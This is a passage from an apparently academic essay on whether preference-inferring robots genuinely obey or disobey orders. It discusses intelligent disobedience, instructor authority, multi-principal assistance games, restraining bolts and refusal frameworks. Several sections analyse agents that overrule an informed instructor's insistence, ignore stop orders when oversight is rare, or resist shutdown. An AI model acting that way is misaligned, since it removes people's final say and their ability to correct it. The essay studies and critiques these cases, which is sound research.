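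An agent can disobey an order and make the best response at the same time, because disobeying requires only that it recognise the order and go against it. If a nurse reads a doctor's order for ten times the normal dose of a drug, realises that he has misplaced a decimal point, and doesn't give that dose, she has made the best response to an imperfect instructor. She has also knowingly gone against his order, and a hospital that asks nurses to report such cases would want to know. Calling her action the best response explains why she chose it, but doesn't establish whether she recognised the order.

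In Hornig and Mirsky's game, the follower's best response to a harmful step is the action they call "disobey", so the same action fits both descriptions. Premises 1 to 3 therefore don't rule out disobedience on their own. The argument works only if the robot, unlike the nurse, also doesn't understand that someone has given it an order.

There is some reason to think the robot doesn't distinguish orders given to it from orders given to others. Suppose the instructor sends two robots to the same address, and the first overhears her tell the second to take route B. If the first robot uses the order only to estimate which route is better for her, its confidence in route A falls from 0.8 to 0.63, exactly as if she had been talking to it. It takes route A in either case, and its calculation doesn't require it to know whom the order was for. A nurse might also learn something from an order to a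 colleague, but she would know that ignoring it wasn't disobedience on her part.

One could still build a robot that records who gave each order to whom and then makes the same calculation. It would at least understand that it had been given an order, so one might say that it disobeyed when it took route A. Arnold and colleagues might disagree, if their title means that a robot that cannot act on an order simply because it is an order cannot disobey one either. The argument therefore shows that the robot in the model doesn't obey, and that it could do everything in the model without disobeying. It leaves open whether another robot that reasons this way could disobey.

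The five-step model of intelligent disobedience that Mirsky describes would at least require such a record. The agent needs standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe. It interprets what the handler wants now and works out the plan behind the command. It then checks whether the plan is consistent with its standing goals and the handler's current ones. If it finds a conflict, it may propose something else, ask a question or override the command. An agent can't explain to its handler why it rejects a command if it has kept only an updated estimate of the handler's preferences.

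### Replacing the instructor with a sensor

One way to test whether an order counts as more than evidence is to replace it with something nobody could obey. Suppose the depot has an electronic board that shows "A" or "B" and is right about the better route exactly as often as the instructor. The robot sees "B" on the board instead of hearing "take route B".

The calculation is the same, so the action is too. Now compare a human driver with the same beliefs about the roads, who obeys the instructor but has no reason to obey a board:

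| How often the source is right | Robot, told "B" by the instructor | Robot, shown "B" by the board | Driver, told "B" by the instructor | Driver, shown "B" by the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | A | B | A |
| 70% | A | A | B | A |
| 90% | B | B | B | B |

The two columns for the robot are identical, but the driver's differ in the first two rows. In the 50% row, the instructor's order is no more informative about the roads than a coin toss, but the driver takes route B anyway because she told him to. In the 90% row, the source doesn't affect either one's choice, so an engineer who tested the robot only with a very reliable instructor would learn nothing from swapping the source.

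The board has to match both the instructor's average accuracy and the pattern of her mistakes. On the noisily rational model, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the board must too. If she tends to repeat the same mistake several days in a row, the board must do the same. Matching her this closely would be hard outside a simulation. A real robot might also treat a person differently for reasons unrelated to obedience, such as being able to ask her what she meant, in which case the board would have to answer questions as well.

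Still, an observer can apply the test without looking inside the robot. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance could use it to compare two descriptions, "it does what she says" and "it does what will probably suit her". On this evidence, the second predicts the robot's behavior better.

### Saying it twice

People often repeat an order when it has no effect, but whether this changes what the robot does depends on whether the instructor reached each order independently. Two independent orders to take route B raise the probability that B is better from about 0.37 to about 0.58, so the robot takes it. The robot is responding to the evidence in her orders rather than to her persistence, since two readings of "B" from the board would have had the same effect.

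Suppose she misread the map this morning and reads out the same wrong note twice. The second order adds no evidence, because she would have given it whether or not B was better. The probability stays at 0.37 and the robot takes route A, even if she repeats the order ten times.

In between, the robot may be unsure whether the second order is a fresh judgment. Let c be the probability that she is just repeating the first one. After two orders to take route B, the odds that B is better are

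0.14 × (0.7 + 0.3c) : 0.24 × (0.3 + 0.7c)

These odds favour B only if c is below about 0.21, so a robot that puts the chance that she is repeating herself higher than that will still take route A.

A person who takes orders would usually interpret a repeated order differently. Suppose a passenger asks a taxi driver to take the bridge, and the driver says the bridge is slow at this hour and suggests the tunnel. The passenger says they know that and asks for the bridge again. Most drivers would now take the bridge. The driver was free to question the order, but the decision is settled once the passenger knows what the driver knows and still insists. If the driver took the tunnel anyway, the passenger would have grounds to complain, even if the driver was right that arriving early would make the passenger's evening more enjoyable.

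*Informed insistence* also affects the inferring robot, but only because a better-informed instructor is a better source of evidence. If hearing about the roadworks makes her right 90% of the time, her next "take route B" alone raises the probability that B is better for her to 0.69, and the robot takes B. Her insistence has less effect when the robot already knows her well. If it has watched her for a year and is 99% sure that A is better for her, her informed order raises the probability for B from 0.01 to only about 0.08, so the robot overrules her and takes A.

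Another kind of agent treats the instructor's first order as a sign of what she wants and may argue with it. Once she has heard its arguments, it treats her answer as a decision that settles the matter. Unlike Raz's soldier Jeremy, this agent can give weight to arguments against the order until she has heard them. It also differs from the blindly obedient robot, which would never have mentioned the roadworks.

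Giving the instructor the final say can reduce the reward. Suppose a robot has worked out which route is better for her and questions the 30% of her orders that are mistaken. If she withdraws two out of three of these when it explains, 10% of her final orders are still mistaken and the robot earns 0.9 per day. It would earn 1 if it overruled every mistaken order and 0.7 if it never questioned her. She therefore gives up 0.1 per day to have the final say, provided the robot is right about what she wants.

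A program can follow a rule of deferring to its user without understanding anything. When DWIM proposes to change NN to N and the user types "N" for "no", DWIM leaves the text alone, however good its guess was. If an agent gives way when an informed instructor insists, it isn't treating the instructor's word only as evidence. We would still need to find out whether it recognises that word as an instruction.

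### People weigh orders too

Soldiers consider whether an order makes sense, and employees quietly ignore orders they think their manager will regret. If people can weigh orders against other things and still count as obedient, it seems unfair to say a robot isn't obedient because it does the same.

The soldier who took the van because the order tipped the balance still obeyed, so weighing an order against other reasons is compatible with obedience. The order gave him a reason to take the van even after he had drawn every conclusion he could from it about what the officer wanted. For the robot, the order has no weight beyond those conclusions. People sometimes treat orders this way too. An employee who thinks "she only said that because she hadn't seen the new figures" and does something else has used her manager's order as evidence. If the employee had followed the order for the same sort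 of reason, she would have been taking advice rather than obeying.

This objection is right that people and robots can't be neatly separated by why they follow orders. The same driver may follow one order because the boss gave it and another because it is good advice.

### Obeying a person rather than an order

One could also say that the robot obeys the instructor rather than her instructions, since it does everything for the sake of what she wants. Scheutz makes a similar point in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, writing that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey".

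The sentence makes sense only if the robot disobeys one thing and obeys another. Scheutz has in mind robots that check whether the outcome of an order would break a law, a moral norm or a rule of etiquette. The delivery robot would instead have to be obeying the instructor's wishes. But serving someone's wishes is usually different from obeying her. Parents serve a baby's wishes without taking orders from it. Similarly, a valet who brings his employer tea before she asks for it serves her well, but he isn't obeying her, because she hasn't told him to do anything.

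Under this use of the word, the robot would also be obeying her whether or not it followed the order, because its only aim is to satisfy her preferences. It could disobey her only by giving up that aim. Mirsky says something similar about agents with full autonomy, which have no human instructions to override and could disobey only by rejecting their mission as a whole. Milli and colleagues could also no longer describe a trade-off between obedience and the value the robot provides, since providing more value would count as being more obedient.

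The objection works if the instructor said at the start, "Get my parcels there as fast as you can, and ignore me if I name the wrong road." If the robot understands this and takes route A because of it, it obeys her general instruction by departing from a particular one. But this requires the robot to act on the general instruction because she gave it. In Milli and colleagues' model, nobody gives one. The designers build the aim into the robot, much as they might build in a preference for smooth roads.

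### An instructor who values being obeyed

The most serious objection is that many people want to be obeyed, separately from wanting what they asked for. If the robot infers preferences, it could infer this one too.

Suppose the instructor gets an extra value v whenever the robot obeys her. After she orders "take route B", route A is worth about 0.63 to her and route B about 0.37 + v, so the robot takes route B if v exceeds about 0.26. If her order gave no information about the roads, v would have to exceed 0.6, because the robot would still be 80% sure that A was better.

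This robot passes the sensor test. It gains nothing by matching the electronic board, so with v at 0.3 it takes route B for her and route A for the board. Its reward now contains the order:

R(s, a, o; θ) = θᵀφ(s, a) + v · [a = o]

where [a = o] is 1 if the action matches the order and 0 otherwise. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore false for this robot. The order gives it a reason to take route B that it didn't have before and that has nothing to do with the roads.

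The robot probably acts both because its instructor told it to and to please her, which is enough for obedience. Like the victim of Hart's gunman, it can do what she says because she said it and still have a further aim, here her satisfaction. Its obedience has a limit. If the better route were worth 5 instead of 1 and she were still right only 70% of the time, v would have to be above about 1.3 for the robot to obey. But many employees would also stop following orders if they had to give up too much to do so. Whether the robot recognises the order as an order is a separate question, because simply comparing two labels could supply [a = o].

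However, a robot with this model can't learn v from the orders the instructor gives. The noisily rational instructor chooses her order as if the robot will carry it out, so being obeyed would then add v to the value of every order she could give. This multiplies exp(Q/β) by the same factor for every order, and the factor cancels in the formula for her choice. She orders route B with the same probability however much or little she cares about being obeyed. The robot has to learn v from something else, such as her complaints when it departs from an order, or her saying "When I say B, I mean B."

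A designer who leaves v out might not notice, because if nothing else is missing, her choice of orders looks ordinary and the robot passes Milli and colleagues' test for missing features. The robot then starts departing from orders, and each departure causes her a loss that the robot doesn't account for.

Carey and Everitt use the same kind of cost in a proof about shutdown. For any policy that might keep running after a person asks it to stop, they construct a case in which the person suffers a penalty α if it doesn't stop. If α is large enough, the person does no better with that policy than with shutdown, whatever else the policy achieves. A designer therefore can't promise that a disobedient policy will benefit people without knowing how much they mind being disobeyed.

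This objection limits the argument from the imperfect instructor to agents whose reward has no term for the order itself, as in Milli and colleagues' model. The argument doesn't hold for every agent that infers preferences, and a designer could make it fail for a given robot by adding that one term.

### Does a technical term do any harm?

Researchers could reply that they use these words only in the sense they defined. "Obedience" is a probability in one paper, and "disobey" is the name of an action in another. Physicists likewise say that a spring does "work" without implying that it labors as a person does.

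This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it is less convincing when researchers draw conclusions about trust from a result. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the leader can ultimately trust the follower to prevent harm. This is correct within the game, but they note that real AI systems make mistakes and could obey a harmful command. They also cite the view that an agent must understand directives before it can intentionally disobey them, although their follower can play perfectly without understanding any.

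They suggest using the game to study how people perceive and trust a system that overrides an instruction. The wording of such a study could affect its results. If participants are told that the robot "disobeyed", some may think of a teenager or a mutineer, whereas if they are told that it "blocked the step", they may think of a lift door. Nobody warns participants that "disobey" has a technical meaning here that differs from its everyday one.

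### Which part to repair

The choice of description matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a company's delivery robot has departed from a third of its instructor's orders, and the instructor is unhappy. The company could fix the robot's model of the instructor, its reward, or how much weight it gives to instructions.

If the robot estimates that she is right 70% of the time, but she has been right 90% of the time, its model of her is wrong. Once the engineers correct the figure, the robot takes route B the first time she asks. It still treats her order as evidence, but now gives it the proper weight.

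If the model of her is accurate but she minds being overruled, the reward is missing v, and the engineers need to add it and give the robot some way to estimate it. If a robot learns from points its designers award, as the floor polisher does, the designers might raise the penalty for carrying on after a stop order.

Neither repair helps if she knew about the roadworks, still insisted on route B, and wants her decision to be final. A better model can make this problem worse, because a robot that has learned her preferences departs from every order it can tell is mistaken. For her decision to be final even then, the designers have to give her instructions authority that doesn't depend on how often she is right. Benavoli and colleagues' strict ranking does this for shutdown orders, and a rule that the robot must take the route she insists on when she knows the relevant facts would do it for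 routes.

Sharma and colleagues face the same choice in interpreting an agent that does a simple sum without the calculator it was supposed to use. They say developers lack clear ways to control how an agent balances finishing its task against following procedure, and they suggest written policies that separate mandatory rules from optional guidance. Such policies help if the agent misjudged which rules the company cared about. But an agent that treats even the word "mandatory" as one more clue to what the company wants may still skip the calculator when it is sure of the answer.

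The company can't tell from the record of departures which repair it needs. The compliance system that Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues designed for groups of agents therefore monitors what agents do, assesses the type of disobedience in a separate step, and only then chooses a response. The engineers could begin assessing the delivery robot by comparing its estimate of the instructor's reliability with her record. They could then see what it does when she repeats the order after hearing its reasons. If they skip this and just train it to follow orders more often, it will also follow the ones she gets wrong, and its model may still contain the mistaken figure of 70%.

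## Why does the idea say less when several people, roles and norms are involved?

Every repair to the delivery robot takes for granted that its orders come from the right person. So does the claim that the robot only picks the best policy given an imperfect instructor. The models behind that claim assume that:

1. One person gives all the orders.
2. The robot serves that person's preferences and nobody else's.
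3. That person is entitled to tell the robot what to do.
4. The robot's actions affect nobody else.

This works for one woman and her parcels, but not for most homes. Suppose a father tells the household robot, "Keep the front door shut until I come down," and goes upstairs to work. While he is there, it starts to snow, and his six-year-old daughter tells the robot to open the door.

### Two orders about one door

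The robot departs from someone's order whatever it does, so we have to say whose order we mean when we ask whether it did as it was told. Measured obedience depends only on the latest order, which here is the daughter's. If her father then gives another order, it depends on his instead.

An observer could measure obedience to the father and the daughter separately. If they disagree on three occasions out of ten and the robot always sides with the father, its measured obedience is 1 to him and 0.7 to her. For a robot that always sides with the daughter, it is 0.7 to him and 1 to her. The formula gives no reason to call either robot more obedient than the other.

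Someone who thinks the robot only optimises can reply that each order is evidence of what the speaker wants. The robot can then estimate both people's preferences and do whatever is best for the two of them together, without having to choose between instructors.

### Adding up preferences

Researchers have worked out versions of this reply. An *assistance game* is a model in which a robot acts for a person whose preferences it doesn't know at first. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to any number of people, who may want very different things. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

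Suppose having the door shut is worth 1 to the father, having it open is worth 2 to the daughter, and neither gets anything from the other outcome. If the robot weights their wishes equally, it opens the door, since 2 is more than 1. If an open door is worth only 0.8 to the daughter, the robot keeps it shut. Neither result depends on who has the right to give orders about the door. With the same numbers, the robot would make the same choices if the person at the door owned the house and the man upstairs were a guest.

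The robot would also struggle to find the numbers. In Milli and colleagues' model, it can infer only the ratio of a person's preferences θ to her unreliability β from her orders. This mattered little with one instructor, but with two people, doubling one person's weights can change which action has the larger sum. A girl whose wish is worth 0.8 gives the same pattern of orders as one whose wish is worth 2, if the first girl's β is 0.4 times the second's. The robot should open the door for one and not the other, but it can't tell from their orders which is which unless it already knows how reliable each girl is.

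The daughter may also exaggerate. If her wish is worth 0.8, she can get the door opened by screaming as if it were worth 2, which takes little effort. Fickinger and colleagues point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to these games. One is Gibbard's theorem, which is roughly that if a procedure chooses among three or more outcomes and no single person dictates the result, somebody will sometimes do better by misrepresenting what they want.

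One remedy is to make people give up some reward when they pretend. In the game that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, people first choose among the options for themselves, and then the robot takes over. Suppose the daughter spends some afternoons choosing between the playroom and the garden, and she prefers the playroom by 1 point an afternoon. If convincing the robot that she loves the garden would gain her 6 points later, she gains overall by pretending for three afternoons but loses by pretending for eight. A second paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that if people get a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions, those actions straightforwardly reveal their preferences.

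But suppose this works perfectly and the robot knows that the values are exactly 1 and 2. It now has a genuine reason to open the door, yet it still has no information about whether the daughter is allowed to decide.

### Why authority is not a larger weight

The designers could count the father's preferences three times. Keeping the door shut would then score 3 and opening it 2. But if the daughter's wish were worth 4, the robot would open the door, even though her father's instruction made no exception for how much she wanted it open. The designers could instead weight his preferences so heavily that hers never outweigh them. Then even his faintest preference would override hers, including about which of her toys the robot fetches.

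The father's authority differs from a weight on his preferences because it lets him decide regardless of what he prefers. His order stands even if he doesn't care about the door and gave the order only because his wife asked him to. He can also let his daughter have the door opened while still preferring it shut. If he goes out, he can leave the grandmother in charge, even if the robot knows nothing about what she likes.

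The extra value v that an instructor may put on being obeyed doesn't solve this problem either. A six-year-old may mind being ignored far more than her father does, in which case adding v for both of them favours her.

The problem is that children lack the authority to give the robot orders about the door, not that they have poor judgement. A neighbour who is a retired security guard might know better than the father when it is safe to open a front door. The robot might do well to listen to his advice, but he can't give it orders about somebody else's door either.

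The robot therefore needs a norm about who decides what. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), norms can be legal, social or ethical. Some are written down and others emerge from people's interactions, and they vary between cultures and situations and change over time. Logicians who study obligation and permission distinguish *regulative* norms from *constitutive* norms. A regulative norm requires, allows or forbids something, like "keep the door shut". A constitutive norm determines what counts as what, like "in this house, a parent's word counts as an order about the front door". Under that norm, the daughter's words count as a request, even though she phrased them as an order.

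A robot that grasps this norm can obey the father and refuse his daughter's request, rather than seeing only that two people want incompatible things. Hart's gunman isn't entitled to give orders and his victim still obeys him, so obedience doesn't require entitlement. But without some notion of entitlement, the robot can't work out whom it ought to obey, and we can't tell whether refusing the daughter was a fault.

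### People who give no orders

The household has a dog, and the neighbour keeps hens. If the robot opens the door, the dog will get out and the neighbour will lose 3. He hasn't said anything to the robot. In a one-instructor model, his hens matter only if the instructor cares about them.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment that designers might aim for. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on other people. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and continues even after he learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation. The system does what Mark wants, so it has direct alignment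 but lacks social alignment.

If the robot includes the neighbour in its sum, opening the door scores 2 − 3 = −1 and keeping it shut scores 1. The sum would favour opening the door only if the daughter's wish were worth more than 4. Korinek and Balwit also describe a rule that maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. Under that rule the robot never opens the door, however much she wants to see the snow, because the neighbour would end up at −3. Choosing between these rules is an ethical decision that people's preferences about the door can't settle.

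Korinek and Balwit don't think a complete ranking of outcomes for a whole society is achievable. The Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social ranking, unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask AI systems to respect a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. Where people disagree, they may still agree to leave somebody free to choose. Rights work this way, by giving people certain entitlements and leaving much else open.

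Rights come closer than sums to what the robot needs, because a right can establish who decides without establishing what they should decide. Rights also distinguish the neighbour's position from the father's. The neighbour may have a right not to have a dog among his hens, but that doesn't entitle him to give the robot orders.

### The case against learning norms from behaviour

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that a robot would need more than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn all these norms from watching people. They are replying to a proposal to use IRL to make machines behave ethically.

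When we judge one another, we care about what someone intended, what reasons they had, which norms applied and what they would have done in other circumstances. A person standing in a queue can say that she is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work. A system that has learned to associate the words "standing in line" with a certain behaviour can report that association, but the association isn't a reason for standing there. The same behaviour can also come from different norms, and people following the same norm can behave differently. When a patient is in pain, for example, one visitor may call a nurse while another holds the patient's hand. Both are responding to the patient's pain, but a record of their movements would show only two different actions.

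An agent that learns from behaviour will also learn from bad behaviour. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shop that sells a trinket for 30 dollars. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent, and the penalty for getting caught stealing it is 100. Leaving aside a small charge for time spent in the shop, buying the trinket earns 30 and stealing it earns 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent therefore steals whenever p is below 0.3, just as the floor polisher ignored a stop order when the supervisor noticed too rarely. An IRL agent that watches such thieves learns to shoplift too. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem, but they think it is worse for IRL because it is hard to correct the agent by talking to it.

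Even well-behaved people are incomplete teachers, because they seldom show the consequences that prohibitions are meant to prevent. An agent that sees only their behaviour doesn't learn why they avoid some situations altogether.

The most precise objection is that the right action can depend on what happened earlier, which the robot's state may not record. Suppose the robot should lock the door after the last person leaves, and leave it unlocked after someone comes home. In both cases it first shuts the door. If its state records only "the door is shut", the two cases look the same even though they require different actions. A policy that depends only on this state, and always picks the same action in it, either locks the door every time or never does. If people leave and come home in turn, the robot is wrong half the time.

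Arnold and colleagues prove the general point using three abstract states. In one of them, the right action alternates. IRL estimates a reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state. Any such reward can be maximised by a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. A policy of that kind can't follow the alternating norm, so no such reward captures it.

Orders have the same structure. The father gave his order ten minutes ago, but the hall, including the girl, the snow and the shut door, would look the same now if he had said nothing. To follow the order, the robot must keep some record of it.

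Arnold and colleagues accept that adding the missing history to the state would solve the problem for a given norm, but they point out that IRL doesn't determine which parts of the past to keep. If the robot kept all of it, it would never be in the same state twice, and what it learned in one situation would not carry over to the next.

They propose a hybrid instead. The agent stores norms as explicit logical statements and maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In their example, an agent on a three-by-three grid can reach either of two goals, but a norm forbids the one that is easier to reach and may have the higher reward. The agent learns to go to the other goal. They expect explicit norms to carry over to new situations and to be easier to explain and correct. People could teach the agent some norms in words, and it could learn others from examples by inferring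 rules rather than rewards.

A household robot built this way could say, "I kept the door shut because your father told me to", and could stop keeping it shut when he withdrew the instruction. This would be a large improvement over a robot that only updates an estimate of everyone's preferences. The explanation still might not be true, since a program can print a rule that had nothing to do with its choice. An engineer would have to check that removing the rule changes what the robot does.

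### Norms inside reinforcement learning

The proof about alternating norms holds only for agents whose state leaves out the relevant history. Designers can add that history to the state and still use reinforcement learning. In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced one method, the *restraining bolt*, named after the Star Wars device that makes droids obey. They wrote requirements in a logic that can express "always", "eventually" and "until", and gave the agent extra reward for each requirement it satisfied.

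Rewarding an agent for following a norm can backfire, according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). In logic, "if there are pedestrians at the crossing, stop" is true whenever there are no pedestrians. An agent that earns points whenever the statement is true may therefore dawdle on an empty road to collect more points. To avoid this, Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan punished violations instead in 2024.

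The father's order is what they call a *maintenance obligation*, which applies from some trigger until a deadline. They write the condition for violating it as

◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α))

Here β means that the father has given the order, δ that he has come down, and α that the door is shut. ◇ means "at some point", and U means "until". The robot violates the obligation if, at some point after the order and before the father comes down, the door isn't shut.

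A program turns this formula into a small machine that keeps track of the obligation. For the door, it would need to record whether there is no order, an order is in force, or the robot has just broken it. The designers add this record to the robot's state. "Girl at the door, order in force" and "girl at the door, no order" are then different states, and the robot can learn different actions for them. Its reward becomes

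R′ = R − Σ rᵢVᵢ

where R is the reward for its ordinary task, Vᵢ is 1 whenever it violates norm i, and rᵢ is the penalty. If the task reward is 2 for opening the door and 1 for keeping it shut, the penalty has to be more than 1. If opening the door were worth 5, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

Choosing such penalties by trial and error is awkward, especially when norms conflict. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat each norm as a separate objective, rank the norms, and use an algorithm to calculate penalties large enough to enforce the ranking. They prove that if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the violations of every norm, with later violations counting for less. If a violation's weight falls by 10% with each step, a violation ten steps away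 counts as about 0.35, so two violations then count for less than one now.

They also tested how an agent handles a conflict between norms. In a grid world, it had to stay out of dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline took priority. The agent entered a dangerous area once, because it could not otherwise have left the start of the map. Later it could have collected more resources by crossing another dangerous area, but it took the permitted path. Because the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, the designers can switch a norm off by setting its penalty to 0, without retraining the agent. More recently, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined the 2024 version with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, because most earlier methods suited only fairly small worlds.

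Restraining bolts resolve much of the complaint about behaviour. They can also handle entitlement if the designers make the obligation begin only when a parent speaks. But the designers write the rule that labels an event as "a parent gave the order". The agent receives only the label and, as with the renamed actions in Hornig and Mirsky's game, would learn the same policy if the label meant "the traffic light is red". Many of the norms in this research are rules of the road, which no particular person orders a driver to follow. So an agent can keep the door shut for exactly as long as the father said without recognising that anyone gave an order.

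### Robots built to refuse

Researchers in robotics have approached the problem from the other side. They build robots that interpret what people say and decide whether to do it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an instruction. Each gives it a different ground for refusing to open the front door:

| Condition | What the robot might say if the condition fails |
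|---|---|
| Knowledge | "I don't know how this lock works." |
| Capacity | "My arm is broken." |
| Priority and timing | "I'm carrying hot soup." |
| Social role and obligation | "Your father has to ask me that." |
| Permissibility | "The dog would get at the hens." |

Models with only one instructor cannot represent the fourth row. Briggs and Scheutz express it as rules of obligation. The robot is obliged to do what a *supervisor* wants, except for a reserved set of goals that require an *administrator*. In the household, the father might be an administrator, the grandmother a supervisor and the daughter neither. Developers of language models similarly rank instructions by their source.

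A further rule combines obligation with permissibility: the robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and nothing permits it not to. The main permission Scheutz gives is that a robot may refuse an instruction if carrying it out could cause harm, as when a preschooler orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. Whenever the robot is permitted to refuse, the combined rule doesn't give it the goal, even if the risk looks harmless. People, by contrast, often do as they are told even when they are allowed to refuse.

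Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot sat down and stood up when an operator told it to. He then told it to walk forward off the edge of the surface it was standing on, and it declined because there was no support ahead. When he repeated the order, it objected that this was unsafe. He promised to catch it, and it agreed and walked forward at the next command.

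The two refusals sound alike but come from different steps. The first time, the robot accepted the goal, but the action failed when its sonar found no floor ahead. The robot reported this politely, but it was closer to inability than to disobedience. By the second time, the robot had stored the fact that there was no support ahead. It inferred that walking might harm it, so it registered the order but decided not to adopt the goal. It then complied because the promise to catch it created an exception to the rule about harm, not simply because the order was repeated.

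*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes mistakes that a robot makes if it checks only whether it is able to do something. It follows a stranger who asks it to come along. It leaves the common room of a care home to help one resident, when its job is to be available to all of them. When a contractor asks for one more plank, it pulls a board off the neighbour's fence. In this last case, the instructor and the order are both legitimate, but the order doesn't permit the robot to take other people's property.

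### Who could disobey in the full sense?

Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, compare the five-step model of intelligent disobedience with Alexandra Coman and David Aha's "AI rebel agent", another way of describing robots that refuse. Coman and Aha's account includes a stage after the rebellion, in which the agent deals with the consequences. It is also much broader, since it covers robots that rebel by misunderstanding a command or for egoistic motives.

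If a robot opens the door because it misunderstands the father, it has rebelled in this broad sense but hasn't disobeyed him. If it understood him and opened the door to test its new arm, it may have disobeyed him. Mirsky and Stone count neither case as intelligent disobedience, which has to be deliberate by design and for the handler's benefit. But disobedience can also be selfish, as it often is among people.

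The five steps require a robot to understand a lot about its handler, including the handler's goals and plans, but they don't include asking whether the speaker is entitled to give the command. Mirsky also recommends starting with settings in which the objectives of the AI and its human teammates are fully aligned. A guide robot with one handler fits that description, but the case of the father and daughter doesn't, because they disagree and no robot could be fully aligned with both.

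Mirsky sorts disobedience by how much autonomy the agent has. The levels don't track whether it understands instructions:

| Level of autonomy | Mirsky's example of an override | Does the agent have to understand an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor | No |
| 1: support | A grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion | No, it only has to ignore a click |
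| 2: occasional | A robot vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in the way | No, an obstacle sensor is enough |
| 3: limited | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects bleeding | No, it interrupts the operator's own work |
| 4: full, under constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency | Only if it crosses knowing that people have forbidden it |
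| 5: full | A digital farm manager switches to a crop outside its mission | Only if it recognises the mission as something people gave it |

Some people object that these machines don't truly disobey, because developers programmed them to refuse. Mirsky replies that the agent disobeys its user, not its developers, so the refusal is genuine from the user's perspective. This answers the point about programming well, since an employee who refuses a customer's demand because of company policy still refuses the customer. But the user's perspective can't establish that the machine understood the instruction. A cash machine programmed to reject withdrawals above the daily limit also refuses its user, but it doesn't understand the request, so it isn't disobeying.

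Briggs and Scheutz's robot has a better claim to obeying or disobeying than anything in the table. It records who wants what from whom. It responds differently to the same words depending on the speaker's role, and Briggs and Scheutz also demonstrated a refusal because the speaker lacked the right relationship to the robot. Apart from the reserved goals, a supervisor's wish obliges the robot whatever its content, which is close to what Hart meant by a content-independent reason. The robot can also recognise the order, refuse it and say why. This seems enough for the "some understanding" that *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey* requires, at least for simple commands like "walk forward".

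However, the robot's rules depend on what the supervisor wants, which the robot can infer without receiving an order. If the grandmother sighed that she would love some fresh air, the robot could treat her wish as binding. Its explanations come from hand-written cases. Engineers also wrote its rules about roles, so it is not a reinforcement-learning agent. The agents with restraining bolts do learn, but they may treat an order as just another label. A designer could combine the two approaches by training an agent that uses explicit records of speakers, orders and roles. Such an agent could disobey in the full sense if those records guided its actions and it applied them sensibly in new situations.

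### How people respond when a robot says no

A robot's refusal is of little use if people repeat the order until it obeys. Briggs and Scheutz tested this with towers of soda cans. Each participant met a Nao robot as it was finishing a red tower, and then had to tell it to knock the towers down. It knocked over the others without protest. When told to destroy the red one, it protested, and if the participant persisted, it began to show signs of distress. After three repeated requests, it knocked the red tower down.

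Briggs and colleagues report that nearly all the participants who didn't save the red tower for last responded to the protest by sending the robot to another tower. Most of those who came back to the red tower tried again, but roughly a third to a half ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) found no significant difference in people's behaviour between a small humanoid robot and a non-humanoid one.

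People may stop giving an order without trusting the robot that objected to it. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked 60 volunteers from two US Navy centres about a pair of imaginary warehouse robots, and analysed the answers of the 55 who passed their attention checks. Both robots carried out an ordinary order to move a pallet. A worker then told each robot to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One said "Okay" and did it. The other refused, explaining that it would break safety regulations. Every participant rated both robots:

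| Measure | Robot that complied | Robot that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance (0–5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals (0–5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| "Trustworthy" (0–5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants did rate the refusing robot as slightly less predictable, and unsurprisingly as worse at following directions.

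The refusing robot was always right, however, and participants considered only one kind of hazard. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that a robot that sometimes refuses without good reason might be trusted less than one that always complies. The refusing robot also gave a reason, while the obedient one said only "Okay". On one of the trust scales, the refusing robot's biggest lead was on whether it "provides appropriate information". To find out how much of the trust came from the refusal itself, the experiment would need a robot that refuses without explaining why, and another that points out the blocked exit but puts the pallet there anyway.

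## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning obey or disobey?

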